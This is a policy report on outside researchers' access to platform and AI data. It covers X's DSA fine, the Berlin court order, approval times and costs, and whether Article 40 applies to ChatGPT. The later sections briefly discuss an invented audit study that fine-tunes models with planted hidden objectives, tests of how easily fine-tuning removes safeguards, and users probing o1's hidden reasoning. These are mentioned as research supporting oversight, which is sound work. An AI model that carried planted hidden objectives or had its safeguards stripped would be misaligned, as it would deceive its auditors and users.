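The Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop. In August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and Facebook's official advertising archive.

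Facebook called the extension unauthorised scraping and said it had acted in line with its privacy obligations under its consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission. It had some reason to distrust a design that relied on users' consent after Cambridge Analytica, where users who consented had also exposed their friends' data. The researchers replied that their extension collected advertisements, not anyone's private posts.

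Two days after the shutdown, a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the decree did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook conceded that the decree had not required the shutdown, but it did not restore the researchers' accounts at that point. The same decree had delayed Social Science One.

### The reasons providers give

Companies have reason to fear giving access, because they can be held responsible for an outsider's misuse. Facebook was fined after Cambridge Analytica misused its users' data.

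X gave the European Commission a longer list of objections. It said that someone posing as a researcher could collect information for a competitor or a hostile government. It also said that public posts can be sensitive, for example if a user later deletes them, and that a large collection can reveal patterns that no single post does. X wanted to protect its trade secrets too. It said that scrapers can strain its servers with billions of requests and that they reduce revenue from its paid interface.

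The Commission answered that X sells the same data, in the same detail, to anyone who pays. A hostile government can afford the $5,000 a month. X also invited applicants to look at its paid plans in its rejection emails, and few of its rejections mentioned privacy or security. This evidence badly weakens X's privacy argument, but the Commission's answer wouldn't work against a company that sold no such access. The objection about server costs is stronger, at least for large-scale scraping.

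X also complained that the Commission kept comparing its programme with Twitter's more generous one. This complaint seems fair, because companies have a reason to offer less if regulators treat a voluntary programme as the minimum for later years.

### The decision against X

The €120 million fine was the first for a breach of the DSA. It also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and its poor advertising archive. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) puts the share for researcher access at €40 million, based on a partly redacted copy of the decision that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee had released as evidence of European censorship. The Commission has since published the 181-page decision, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

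Marsh and Seiling report that X had accepted just 4.7% of applications by May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* gives a rejection rate of 95.8%, which is slightly too high to match. X admitted 12 researchers between late August 2023 and 8 May 2024, whereas Twitter's academic programme had served thousands.

Some of the applications X rejected may have been weak, so its low acceptance rate doesn't show that the rejections were wrong. The Commission listed 12 rejections that looked unjustified and examined four of them closely, comparing what X told the applicants with what X's staff had written internally. X objected, quoting the Commission's analysis, that officials had picked those four because the reasoning looked especially poor. The decision is therefore good evidence that X applied the wrong tests, but it doesn't show how many of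 the rejected researchers deserved access.

The most important dispute was over the word "solely". Public-data access is for researchers who will use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X read this as limiting the whole project, and rejected one study because it seemed to concern misinformation in general. The European Commission replied that the word limits how researchers use the data, so the project itself can be broader.

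X later added that a study should examine X's own systems, such as its algorithms. But the Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks from how people use a service, so a study of a coordinated campaign by X's users can qualify even if it doesn't examine X's algorithms.

X's interpretation also affected the research it approved. One successful applicant deliberately wrote a narrow proposal on election misinformation, expecting that X could not reject it. X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would not study misinformation more broadly.

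The Commission also ruled on who may apply and on what terms:

- **Affiliation:** X's internal instructions had told staff to reject unaffiliated applicants, although public-data access requires no institution. X said there was no evidence that it had done so.
- **Location:** X may not refuse people merely for being outside the EU if they study risks inside it. X had wanted to limit international transfers of personal data. Marsh and Seiling note that X itself has to make such transfers comply with EU privacy law.
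- **Price:** The Act says providers "shall give" access, which the Commission understood to mean free of charge. Even if a fee were lawful, it could not exceed the cost of supplying the data.
- **Delay:** Taking more than two months over an application is undue delay. X had three employees reviewing applications alongside their other work.

The price mattered a great deal. A survey submitted to the Commission documented more than a hundred projects that researchers stopped or cancelled between April and November 2023, after Twitter ended its free programme.

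The Commission did not find a breach in X's practice of initially granting researchers six months of access. By then, X had extended access for all four researchers who had asked.

### Whether researchers may scrape

X's terms banned scraping without its written consent. The European Commission decided that X may not apply such a ban to researchers who meet the conditions for public-data access. These researchers don't need X's permission, because waiting for it could cause undue delay.

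The Commission gave two practical reasons. X's official interface doesn't let researchers test how the recommender system responds to a user's behaviour, and researchers need independently collected posts to check the interface's data for gaps, as in the audits of Instagram and TikTok.

X replied, with some legal basis, that Article 40(12) requires platforms to give access to data but creates no right to take it by a particular method. The Commission relied heavily on recital 98, part of the Act's introductory text, which says that providers "should not prevent" qualifying researchers from using public data. Recitals help courts interpret a law but aren't binding on their own, so the Commission's reliance on one may be among the more vulnerable parts of its decision on appeal.

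### The Berlin ruling

Researchers can also go to court without waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit in Berlin, wanted to look for coordinated manipulation on X before Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. It applied on 5 November 2025, X refused on 12 December, and DRI sued five days later. A regional court dismissed the case before Christmas, ruling that it had no jurisdiction. On 17 February the Berlin appeal court reversed the decision and ordered X to provide access until 30 June, without quotas. The order took immediate effect, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026).

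Much depended on where DRI could sue. Under EU rules, plaintiffs must usually sue a company where it is based, which for X means Ireland. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who were on the winning side, write in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that Irish litigation is expensive and that research projects rarely have money for it. The Berlin court treated the refusal of access as comparable to a tort, a civil wrong for which people can sue where the harm occurs. Since DRI would run its research from Berlin, it could sue there.

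X argued that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation. The court held that organisations qualify too, and that having political aims does not disqualify them.

DRI had lost an earlier case over research on the German election. The regional court granted an injunction and then lifted it because DRI had not shown urgency, heise online's *Data access for researchers* reported. The court thought DRI had waited too long to sue. The second time, DRI set X strict deadlines. X argued that DRI should still have applied earlier, since everyone knew the election was coming. The court disagreed, reasoning that a researcher who sends a complete application may expect an answer within a few weeks and doesn't have to leave time for a lawsuit.

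Even so, DRI had asked for access from 1 January and lost nearly seven weeks of it. Other German courts don't have to follow the ruling. Researchers whose work isn't tied to a fixed date, such as those studying how recommendations affect teenagers over several years, would also find it harder to show that they can't wait for an ordinary trial.

### Arguments over what counts as data

The court ordered X to supply the text and author of each post, information about images and videos, likes, reposts and replies, public profile details including followers' names, and both live and past data within the period.

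X had suggested a much narrower reading to the Commission, arguing that Recital 98's example of public data, "aggregated interactions with content", implied summaries rather than individual records. A summary might show DRI that posts about the election received a million likes, but not that the same 50 accounts had started every popular thread. Elon Musk seemed to be thinking of a different kind of transparency when he wrote after the ruling, "We are open-sourcing our algorithm. Not sure what more they want," as MyJoyOnline reported. The code that ranks posts would not have shown DRI who was posting what.

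Disputes over internal data could be worse, because outsiders don't know what a company records. The recitals of the delegated act help by giving examples, including the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations and the results of its tests of new features. A provider would therefore struggle to claim that these don't count as data.

### Asking to amend a reasoned request

Under Article 40(5) of the DSA, a provider that objects to a coordinator's reasoned request for internal data has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It may do so only if it lacks access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets.

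A provider that objects on either ground must propose another way of giving access, or other data that would serve the same research purpose, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide. Suppose a researcher asks for the exact weights a recommender system gives to different signals, and the platform calls them a trade secret. The platform might offer to let her run tests in a secure environment instead. Potential embarrassment or disagreement with the research question would not be valid grounds for objecting.

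The coordinator has already considered privacy while vetting the researcher, so it is not a separate ground. The list also has no ground covering information that is dangerous in itself, and AI developers would certainly want one.

These rules cover only non-public data. When X cited trade secrets to justify its strict treatment of applications for public data, the European Commission pointed out that the amendment procedure does not apply to those applications.

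### X's remedies and the appeal

X had 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing researcher access and risked further penalties if it didn't comply (eucrim, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission accepted a plan on 15 July 2026 (Pala, 2026, *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches*). X promised eligible researchers free access to public data, faster screening and appropriate volumes of data. It also agreed that its terms would no longer prohibit those researchers from scraping.

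The national regulators' joint board had found the plan only partly adequate and insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several points for X and accepted the plan anyway. X has six months to carry it out, and an independent audit follows. The public may not have audited results until well into 2027, more than three years after the duty began to apply to X.

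Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that the promises will last. The Commission has published few details of the new screening process. Samuel also dislikes X's promise not to exclude eligible researchers "in error", because it implies that the earlier rejections were honest mistakes. In a tracker of applications run by the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project on Article 40, no applicant to X had received direct access, and some described seemingly endless rounds of questions. Applicants choose whether to report their cases, so the tracker may overrepresent bad experiences.

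The change to the terms could also achieve less than it appears to. The Commission's announcement covers contractual bans on scraping and doesn't mention technical blocks, so X's servers may still reject a researcher's scraper that the terms now permit.

X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the decision addresses, has also gone to court to annul the decision or at least the fines, according to EUR-Lex's *Case T-120/26* (2026). An appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, but if this one succeeds, X would have much less reason to keep the promises. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, to which many platform researchers belong, has asked to intervene.

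### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

The Commission also opened proceedings over public-data access against TikTok in February 2024, AliExpress in March, Facebook and Instagram in April, and Temu in October.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its tools. TikTok said that loosening its safeguards would bring the DSA into conflict with EU privacy law, and asked regulators to explain how to comply with both. The Commission had reached the same stage with X in July 2024, 17 months before fining it.

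AliExpress settled with the Commission, which made the company's commitments legally binding in June 2025, including one on data access for researchers. If AliExpress breaks them, the Commission can fine it for that alone. The settlement took about half as long as getting an accepted plan from X, but it produced no detailed reasoning that a researcher could cite against another platform.

### What made providers move

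| Pressure | Case | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation, fine and threat of daily penalties | X | 31 months from opening to accepted plan | Promises to all eligible researchers, not yet audited |
| Investigation and settlement | AliExpress | 15 months | Binding commitments |
| Court order | DRI against X | 2 months from lawsuit to order | Access for one organisation until June 2026 |
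| Publicity and a regulator's letter | Ad Observatory | 2 days | Facebook dropped its legal argument but kept the accounts closed |
| Funders' ultimatum and a public protest | Social Science One | 6 months | Facebook released the data with added noise |

The dates in the European Commission's decision suggest that X began responding to regulatory pressure long before it faced a fine. The Commission sent its first request for information on 12 October 2023, and X opened an application form four weeks later. The Commission opened proceedings on 18 December, and X approved its first applicants on 26 January 2024. X resumed posting on its academic forums and extended researchers' access only after the preliminary findings of July 2024. It may have planned some of these steps anyway.

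Each reaction was also small. X opened an application form and then rejected nearly everyone who applied. It made the broader promises only when it faced daily penalties. Those penalties may have influenced X more than the fine did, because a fine for past conduct costs the same whether or not the company improves.

Courts can be much quicker, but somebody has to bring each case. A commercial law firm and a nonprofit that specialises in strategic litigation supported DRI in its case. Publicity has mostly worked when it attracted the attention of someone with legal authority. The funders' threat to leave Social Science One had little effect.

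### What to expect from AI developers

Some of these methods already have counterparts in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed users who had probed the hidden reasoning of its o1 model, warning that they could lose access. That resembles a platform enforcing its terms against researchers, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop competitors from copying the reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI cited users' privacy when it resisted giving The New York Times 20 million ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case. The same year it sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, partly to find out who funded them. None of these users or organisations was asking to train a model, so these cases are weaker evidence about research access than X's lawsuit.

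Developers charge for fine-tuning, but there is no good evidence that they set prices to keep researchers away. Repeated questions and disputes over definitions are only predictions for training access, because a developer with no duty to provide it can refuse. X closed Twitter's academic programme outright before the DSA applied to it, and started sending out questionnaires once the law required it to consider applications. If a legislature creates a right to train closed models, disputes over what "access" and "model" mean will probably follow.

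Researchers would then be in a weaker position than those who study platforms. A researcher whom X rejects can still collect some public posts, but nobody can fine-tune a closed model unless the developer runs the job or hands over the weights. Permission to scrape has no real equivalent here, so a rule that only forbids developers from obstructing researchers would achieve little. The rule would have to require developers to provide training access.

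The contract should therefore do as the Berlin court did and list what the developer must supply: the named model, the training methods, the adjustable settings, the logs and continued use of the tuned models. It should limit the developer to one set of questions, all relevant to the published criteria, and require written reasons for a refusal. It should also let researchers seek an urgent ruling where they work. Having to sue in California would deter a small nonprofit from enforcing its rights, much as having to sue in Ireland deters European researchers.

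*Illustration.* The developer asks the nonprofit researcher for a list of all her employer's donors. The panel tells her to disclose only who funds this study. The developer then objects that the 20 compromised models would not be used "solely" for safety research, because the team might also write a general paper on persuasion. The panel replies that the limit applies to how the team uses the models, and the team agrees to use them only for the audit study. Finally, the developer offers a summary of each run instead of the training logs. The contract names the logs, so the panel orders the developer to supply them, with confidential server details removed.

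## Approval times, fees and throughput

A programme can have fair rules and a cooperative provider and still be too slow or expensive for most researchers. Delay does more harm to research on AI models than to research on old census records, because developers keep replacing the models.

### Waiting for a first census result

The Census Bureau takes at most 12 weeks to decide on a proposal for an FSRDC project. Clearance, which starts only after that decision, takes at least another three to four months, or about 13 to 17 weeks. Output review adds about six weeks. In weeks, that makes

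12 + (13 to 17) + 6 = 31 to 35.

So a team waits seven or eight months, not counting research time, before it can show a first result to anyone outside. This total is rough, because the 12 weeks are a maximum, the clearance time is a minimum and the six weeks are typical. The wait is longer if agencies that supplied some of the data also want to review the proposal. The team also needs time beforehand to write the proposal and arrange access to a center.

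Clearance adds so much because it starts late. The Bureau avoids investigating people whose projects it then rejects, but everyone else waits at least three more months. The same durations in a different order would give shorter totals:

| Order of steps | Project review | Clearance | Output review | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance after approval, as now | 12 | 13–17 | 6 | 31–35 |
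| Clearance during project review | 12 | 13–17, starting at the same time | 6 | 19–23 |
| Researchers accredited in advance | 12 | None | 6 | 18 |

Britain's five-year accreditation is close to the last row, at least for a researcher's second and later projects.

### Deadlines for non-public data in the EU

A coordinator has 80 working days to issue a reasoned request, which is 16 weeks if there are no holidays. The European Commission mentions extra checks on transfers of data abroad and risks to the EU's security as possible reasons for taking longer.

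An amendment request and the coordinator's answer can each add 15 days, so a disputed access request can take about 20 weeks before mediation starts. The coordinator sets a time limit for mediation, and the mediator can end it early in some circumstances. The provider must tell the coordinator that researchers have access within three working days of their getting it.

Social Science One had no such timetable, and its founders' estimate of two months turned into twenty.

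### The first applications

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first decisions under the new procedure. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted TikTok data to study paid political content after Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application about 80 working days later, on 19 February 2026, because it failed five of the seven conditions.

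One of the five failures was clerical. All three researchers worked at universities, but they sent proof of this in a language other than English or Irish, the only two the Irish regulator accepts. The team also hadn't shown enough about its commercial independence, data security, need for the data and time frames, or what it would publish.

The team found the procedure hard even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They applied before the regulators had published important guidance, and they prepared the application to the standard of a research grant. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal filing by the university and to involve its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is probably good advice, but the 80 days don't include the work it adds.

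An AI programme could avoid the clerical failures by checking every application for missing or unusable documents within a week of submission, so that no applicant waits four months to learn that an employment contract needs translating.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported a Commission official's statement that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer to granting it.

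The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's coordinator, had counted nine applications by 27 January, according to its *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026). Six of the applicants withdrew because they could use the simpler public-data route. By June the agency had forwarded three applications to Ireland, of which one had failed and two were still open, according to its *Bericht des Digital Services Coordinator* (2026). The Dutch team's failed application hadn't gone through Germany, so at least two applications had failed by then.

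The six withdrawals suggest that a training programme should use a short form to check whether a team needs special access before the team writes a full application.

Coordinators had still not approved any applications by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on Katrin Weller's talk. By then the delegated act had been in force for 46 weeks. The regulators' deadline of 80 working days had also passed for any application submitted before 19 May, unless the count had started late because the application was incomplete. Weller also said that coordinators ask researchers several rounds of questions before they consider approving an application.

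### Whether AlgorithmWatch had access

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), published on 4 September, appears to contradict this. It says that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. But the press release it links to, from October 2025, says only that AlgorithmWatch was requesting the data.

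AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the organisation sent its request to the German coordinator. The organisation wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine seem to have mistaken an application for an approval of access. Weller's statement twelve days later supports that reading.

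This was AlgorithmWatch's second attempt. It had first applied on 17 February 2024, the day the access rules were supposed to take effect, for a study of chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections. The procedure came into force 20 months later, after the elections.

It is less clear whether any project had been approved by the end of 2026. On 17 November, Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, described the procedure at a meeting in Paris hosted by CASD, the French secure data centre. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* covers his remarks and mentions no approved project. This is weak evidence that there were none, because a short news report could easily leave out a first approval.

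### How many projects a programme can handle

Attendees at the Paris meeting also heard that France's Comité du secret statistique, which decides on access to confidential administrative data, handles nearly 750 requests a year, or about 14 a week. Researchers can apply to it for access to 579 sources instead of approaching each body that holds data. By comparison, the DSA coordinators received fewer than two applications a week up to May. France has an advantage because the data come from public bodies, not from companies that may resist. Still, its experience suggests that a central body can handle hundreds of requests a year.

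Programme planners can estimate how many applications will be open at once by multiplying the number that arrive each week by the number of weeks each one takes. At 100 applications a year, about 31 are open at any time if the process takes 16 weeks, and about eight if it takes four.

A slow approval process can involve the same amount of work as a fast one. If each application needs 20 hours of expert time, 100 applications need 2,000 hours, a little more than a year's full-time work for one person. An application that takes 16 weeks therefore spends most of that time waiting for someone to work on it. A programme can often shorten the process without hiring more reviewers by having them work at the same time instead of one after another. It needs some spare capacity, because applications tend to arrive in bursts before funding deadlines.

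Rejections also create work, because many applicants resubmit a corrected version. Each FSRDC has an administrator who reads drafts before researchers submit them. The Census Bureau says this shortens the process and makes approval more likely.

### Who pays at the research data centers

America's DataHub's *Expanding Equitable Access to Restricted-Use Data through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* describes how research data centers were funded when the network had 33 of them. A university or Federal Reserve Bank provides the room, appoints an executive director and reimburses the Census Bureau for the center's administrator. Nearby institutions can join a consortium and pay dues so their researchers can get the administrator's help. Centers may also charge individual researchers or their employers.

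| Charge | Who sets it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a center | The center's executive director | Varies by location |
| Agency data and, at some agencies, clearance | Each agency | Varies by agency |
| Linking a researcher's own records about people | The Census Bureau | At least $25,000 per dataset in the 2024 fiscal year |

The linking fee covers the Bureau's costs, mainly staff. A team with two datasets should expect to pay at least $50,000 before it can analyse the linked files. The Bureau's estimate is valid for a year, so a team whose grant arrives late may need a new estimate.

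This system works well for researchers whose university already belongs to a consortium. America's DataHub reports that most users are professors and graduate students at research-intensive universities that host or are near a center. Cost is part of the reason, but other researchers may also not know that the centers exist or may lack time for the required training.

A monthly charge makes long studies expensive. X charged $5,000 a month before it promised eligible researchers free access. At that price, a six-month study would have cost $30,000 in fees, and one that had to follow users for several years would have cost far more.

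Europe's new system for sharing health data will also raise the question of who can afford access. Data holders may charge for preparing the data, and researchers must also pay for staff and computing. Fees that match the cost of access are fair to the provider, but they still exclude people who can't pay. According to Alliancy, Marie Zins of the French data protection authority warned at the Paris meeting that the best-funded teams may benefit most.

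### Models that change during the wait

An eight-month wait hardly changes the usefulness of a 2015 census file, but it may make a frontier model less useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that leading models stayed at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change four or five times during a process as long as the Census Bureau's.

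A model can still be useful for research after newer ones surpass it, because people keep using older models and an audit method that fails on one may well fail on its successor. Retirement is a bigger problem because it ends the experiment. OpenAI gave its remaining fine-tuning customers about 35 weeks' notice that new training would end. If a customer had needed census-style approval and clearance first, it would have spent 25 to 29 of those weeks waiting, leaving six to ten for training.

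A shorter review would help, but the programme also needs approvals that last longer than one version of a model. The panel could approve a project for a family of models, such as all the small models in one developer's current series, and let the team choose the version when it starts training. The approval would carry over to later versions unless the developer's own tests showed a relevant new danger, in which case the panel would review only that danger.

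The French committee is studying a similar approach, which combines broader authorisations with continuous checks on how researchers use the data. This could suit training access even better, because every training job already passes through the developer's systems.

The programme should also check people's identities before they have a project. Some of them will never apply, but an identity check is cheap. Background investigations for hazardous work cost more and can wait until there is a specific proposal.

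Once training starts, the team's comparisons are valid only if the base model stays the same. The contract's fixed period of access should therefore cover that exact version until the audits and peer review are over, with a minimum of perhaps a year. Instead of keeping the model running all that time, the developer could store the weights and load them for a few agreed weeks, as long as its engineers kept the old software working.

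### What training access would cost

For a small study, staff time may well cost more than computing. If each training file has 500 examples of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and each run goes through the file three times, one run uses 1.5 million tokens and 20 runs use 30 million. The audits could use 100 million if five auditors each have 1,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens with each of the 20 models.

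The prices below are assumptions for the sake of the calculation, not any developer's actual rates.

| Item | Assumed quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 million tokens at $100 per million | $3,000 |
| Audits | 100 million tokens at $10 per million | $1,000 |
| An engineer and a reviewer | Two weeks each at $4,000 a week | $16,000 |
| Total | | $20,000 |

On these figures, 50 such projects a year would cost $1 million, four fifths of it for staff, plus the cost of building and securing the service. For other kinds of research, computing could easily cost more than staff. Reinforcement fine-tuning costs more because the model has to produce many answers for the grader to score, and a team that runs its own code on a cluster may need to reserve expensive machines for days.

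The developer should pay for computing, since it owns the machines and can provide time on them at cost. It could set aside a fixed amount each year and let the intermediary divide it among projects. The independent trust that King and Persily suggested should pay the intermediary's staff, so that the developer can't cut the reviewers' pay after a paper embarrasses it.

Researchers should pay nothing for a standard project. Well-funded teams could pay the extra cost of unusually large experiments, which would stop a few of them from using up the computing budget. An application fee would raise little money and deter the people least sure of being accepted. Consortium dues would probably reproduce the American pattern, in which most users are at a few rich universities.

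In this illustration, the panel checks the application for missing documents within a week and decides on it within four. It checks the three researchers' identities during the same four weeks. Output review takes one more week, so the team waits five weeks in total instead of 31 to 35. The approval covers a family of models, and the team picks the newest version when it starts training. The developer releases a successor during the audits but keeps the chosen version available, as the contract requires. The team finishes the 20 runs on the old version and uses some leftover computing time to repeat two of them on the new one. The developer pays for the computing, the trust pays for the panel's engineer and reviewer, and the nonprofit pays only its researcher's salary.

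## What Article 40 will reach at ChatGPT

No existing law requires an AI developer to offer the training programme costed above. But from January 2027, OpenAI will have to give outside researchers some of its data, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Google already has this duty for its search engine, but ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal (2026).

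### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and returns results "in any format". The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT "a hybrid service" and counts it as a search engine because one of the ways it answers prompts is to search the web. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* explained that ChatGPT can send users to a website if they ask, and said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

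OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly EU users in the six months to 31 March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. The figure for the previous six months was 120.4 million, and Euronews (2025) noted that it left out people who used ChatGPT without searching. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing. Companies calculate these numbers themselves and the Commission doesn't vouch for their methods, but OpenAI's figure is so far above the threshold that correcting a counting error would probably not bring it below.

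The classification is easier to challenge than the user count. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for the designation six months before it happened, but conceded that no court had yet interpreted the definition for generative AI.

### Search alone or the whole chatbot

People use ChatGPT for many things besides search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries. If that is right, a duty limited to search would leave out more than half of queries, probably including many conversations in which people confide in ChatGPT about their mental health.

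Vermeulen and Lemoine make the main textual argument for covering chat. A designated provider must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", which may include the chat function. The Commission also claims the power to investigate "where applicable, any related system", but its announcement doesn't settle whether chat is one.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and treat chat itself as search. They point out that ChatGPT determines automatically when to search the web, and they cite recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which describes a chatbot that searches websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces a single answer. This is a good argument for covering the whole of any answer that used a search, since nobody could cleanly separate the search results from the model's existing knowledge. Their argument about answers given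 without web access is weaker. They compare the knowledge stored in a model's parameters to a search engine's index, but the definition of a search engine requires a search of websites, which the model doesn't perform when it answers from its parameters alone.

Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata took the opposite view in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*. He argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and that regulators should distinguish tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborated answers.

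The Commission's earlier decisions give his side some support. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because 51.7 million people used its Channels feature, according to PPC Land. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that it designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its messaging. They don't think the ChatGPT decision separates the product's functions, but these two examples show that the Commission can apply the strictest duties to one part of an app. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether splitting them would leave gaps.

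The most defensible reading probably lies between the two positions. Article 40 should reach every answer that used a search, along with the systems that produced it, such as the model, its safeguards and the mechanism that decides whether to search. It is doubtful whether it also reaches conversations that never use the web.

OpenAI's first risk assessment will show how the company interprets the law. It will also affect researchers, because the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency expects data catalogues to cover the risks providers identify in these assessments. If OpenAI assesses only search, its catalogue may describe little else, and researchers would have to guess what other data to request.

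### What a vetted researcher could request

OpenAI's European base is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán would decide on requests for internal data. The table matches some possible requests to types of data and to the systemic risks in Article 34. The delegated act's examples include personalisation data and feature tests. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency also wants catalogues to include data on the measures a provider takes against risks.

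| Possible request | Closest data type | Systemic risk | If the duty covers only search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of news queries and of the sources ChatGPT found, ranked and cited | Data used to personalise recommendations | Harm to freedom of information and media pluralism | Covered |
| Tests of how a new model answers questions about an election | Results of feature tests | Harm to elections and civic discourse | Covered where the model searched |
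| Tests of whether a memory feature makes teenagers use ChatGPT for longer | Results of feature tests | Harm to minors and mental well-being | Doubtful |
| How often safeguards stop requests for illegal goods, and how often they fail | Data on measures against risks | Spread of illegal content | Covered where the model searched |
| How often ChatGPT directs people who mention self-harm to a helpline | Data on measures against risks | Harm to mental well-being | Doubtful |

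The first match is loose, because choosing sources for an answer differs from personalising a feed. But AlgorithmWatch set a precedent for the request when it applied for data on Google's AI summaries.

Lorente and Gardhouse quote OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT search uses third-party search providers, so another company may hold some ranking data that OpenAI can't access. OpenAI could then ask for an amendment on that ground, and the regulator would have to check whether this is true. A researcher could avoid some of that dispute by asking for the search results that ChatGPT received and the ones it cited.

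OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, but a coordinator may take 80 working days to decide. Temporary chats from the day of the application would normally be gone by then. Totals that OpenAI stores for longer are safer to request, and they expose less about individual users.

Researchers should also insist on the changelogs that the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says should come with the data, since OpenAI may replace the model during the period they study. OpenAI must assess risks before it introduces functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) expects this requirement to matter more for AI providers because their systems change quickly. Each assessment could give researchers more tests to ask about.

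Public-data access will probably yield less at ChatGPT than at a social network, where many people can see the same post. ChatGPT writes a new answer for each user in a private conversation. The clearest public materials are the archive of advertisements that OpenAI must publish and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and can list for others. Users can also share a conversation through a link, but Lorente and Gardhouse found no public directory of these links, so researchers can't search the shared conversations.

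Researchers could instead send ChatGPT thousands of prompts and collect the answers. The Commission's decision against X suggests that OpenAI couldn't use its terms to stop qualifying researchers from collecting public data automatically. It is less clear that an answer to a researcher's own prompt counts as public data.

### Whether Article 40 could require a training run

Article 40 gives researchers access to data, whereas a fine-tuning run is a service that the developer performs on a model, using examples the researcher supplies. The tuned model and its answers don't exist before the run, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency gives nonexistent data as an example of what could justify a provider's request for an amendment. Researchers get access through a data transfer or a secure environment, and neither involves making a new model to order.

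Article 40 probably doesn't entitle anyone to a training run. This is a reading of the text, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

Weights and checkpoints are a harder case. The DSA's definitions don't include "data", so a researcher could argue that these stored files of numbers qualify. She would also have to show that she needs them to study a systemic risk in the EU and that her request is proportionate. For most questions about elections or teenagers, logs and test results would be enough. She would have a stronger case if she were studying whether the model's internal activity reveals a political bias that doesn't appear in its answers.

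OpenAI's strongest objection would be that releasing the weights endangers its trade secrets and security. The regulator could respond by ordering OpenAI to provide access in a secure environment instead of transferring the weights.

That could, in theory, lead to training access. A researcher with the weights in such an environment could argue that fine-tuning a copy is her method of analysis, and that the delegated act's rules on analytical tools and computing power protect it. But the regulator would first have to accept that weights are data, that she needs them and that the environment is safe enough. Even then, it could forbid training in the access conditions, so this route is too uncertain to plan a study around.

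Researchers could more realistically request records of training that OpenAI has already done. If the company has fine-tuned a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, researchers could ask for the results as evidence of whether a measure against a systemic risk works. In the invented study, the three researchers might learn how OpenAI's auditors performed in earlier tests, if the company had run any. They still couldn't choose the planted objectives or keep the answers from the auditors.

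### What regulators can demand

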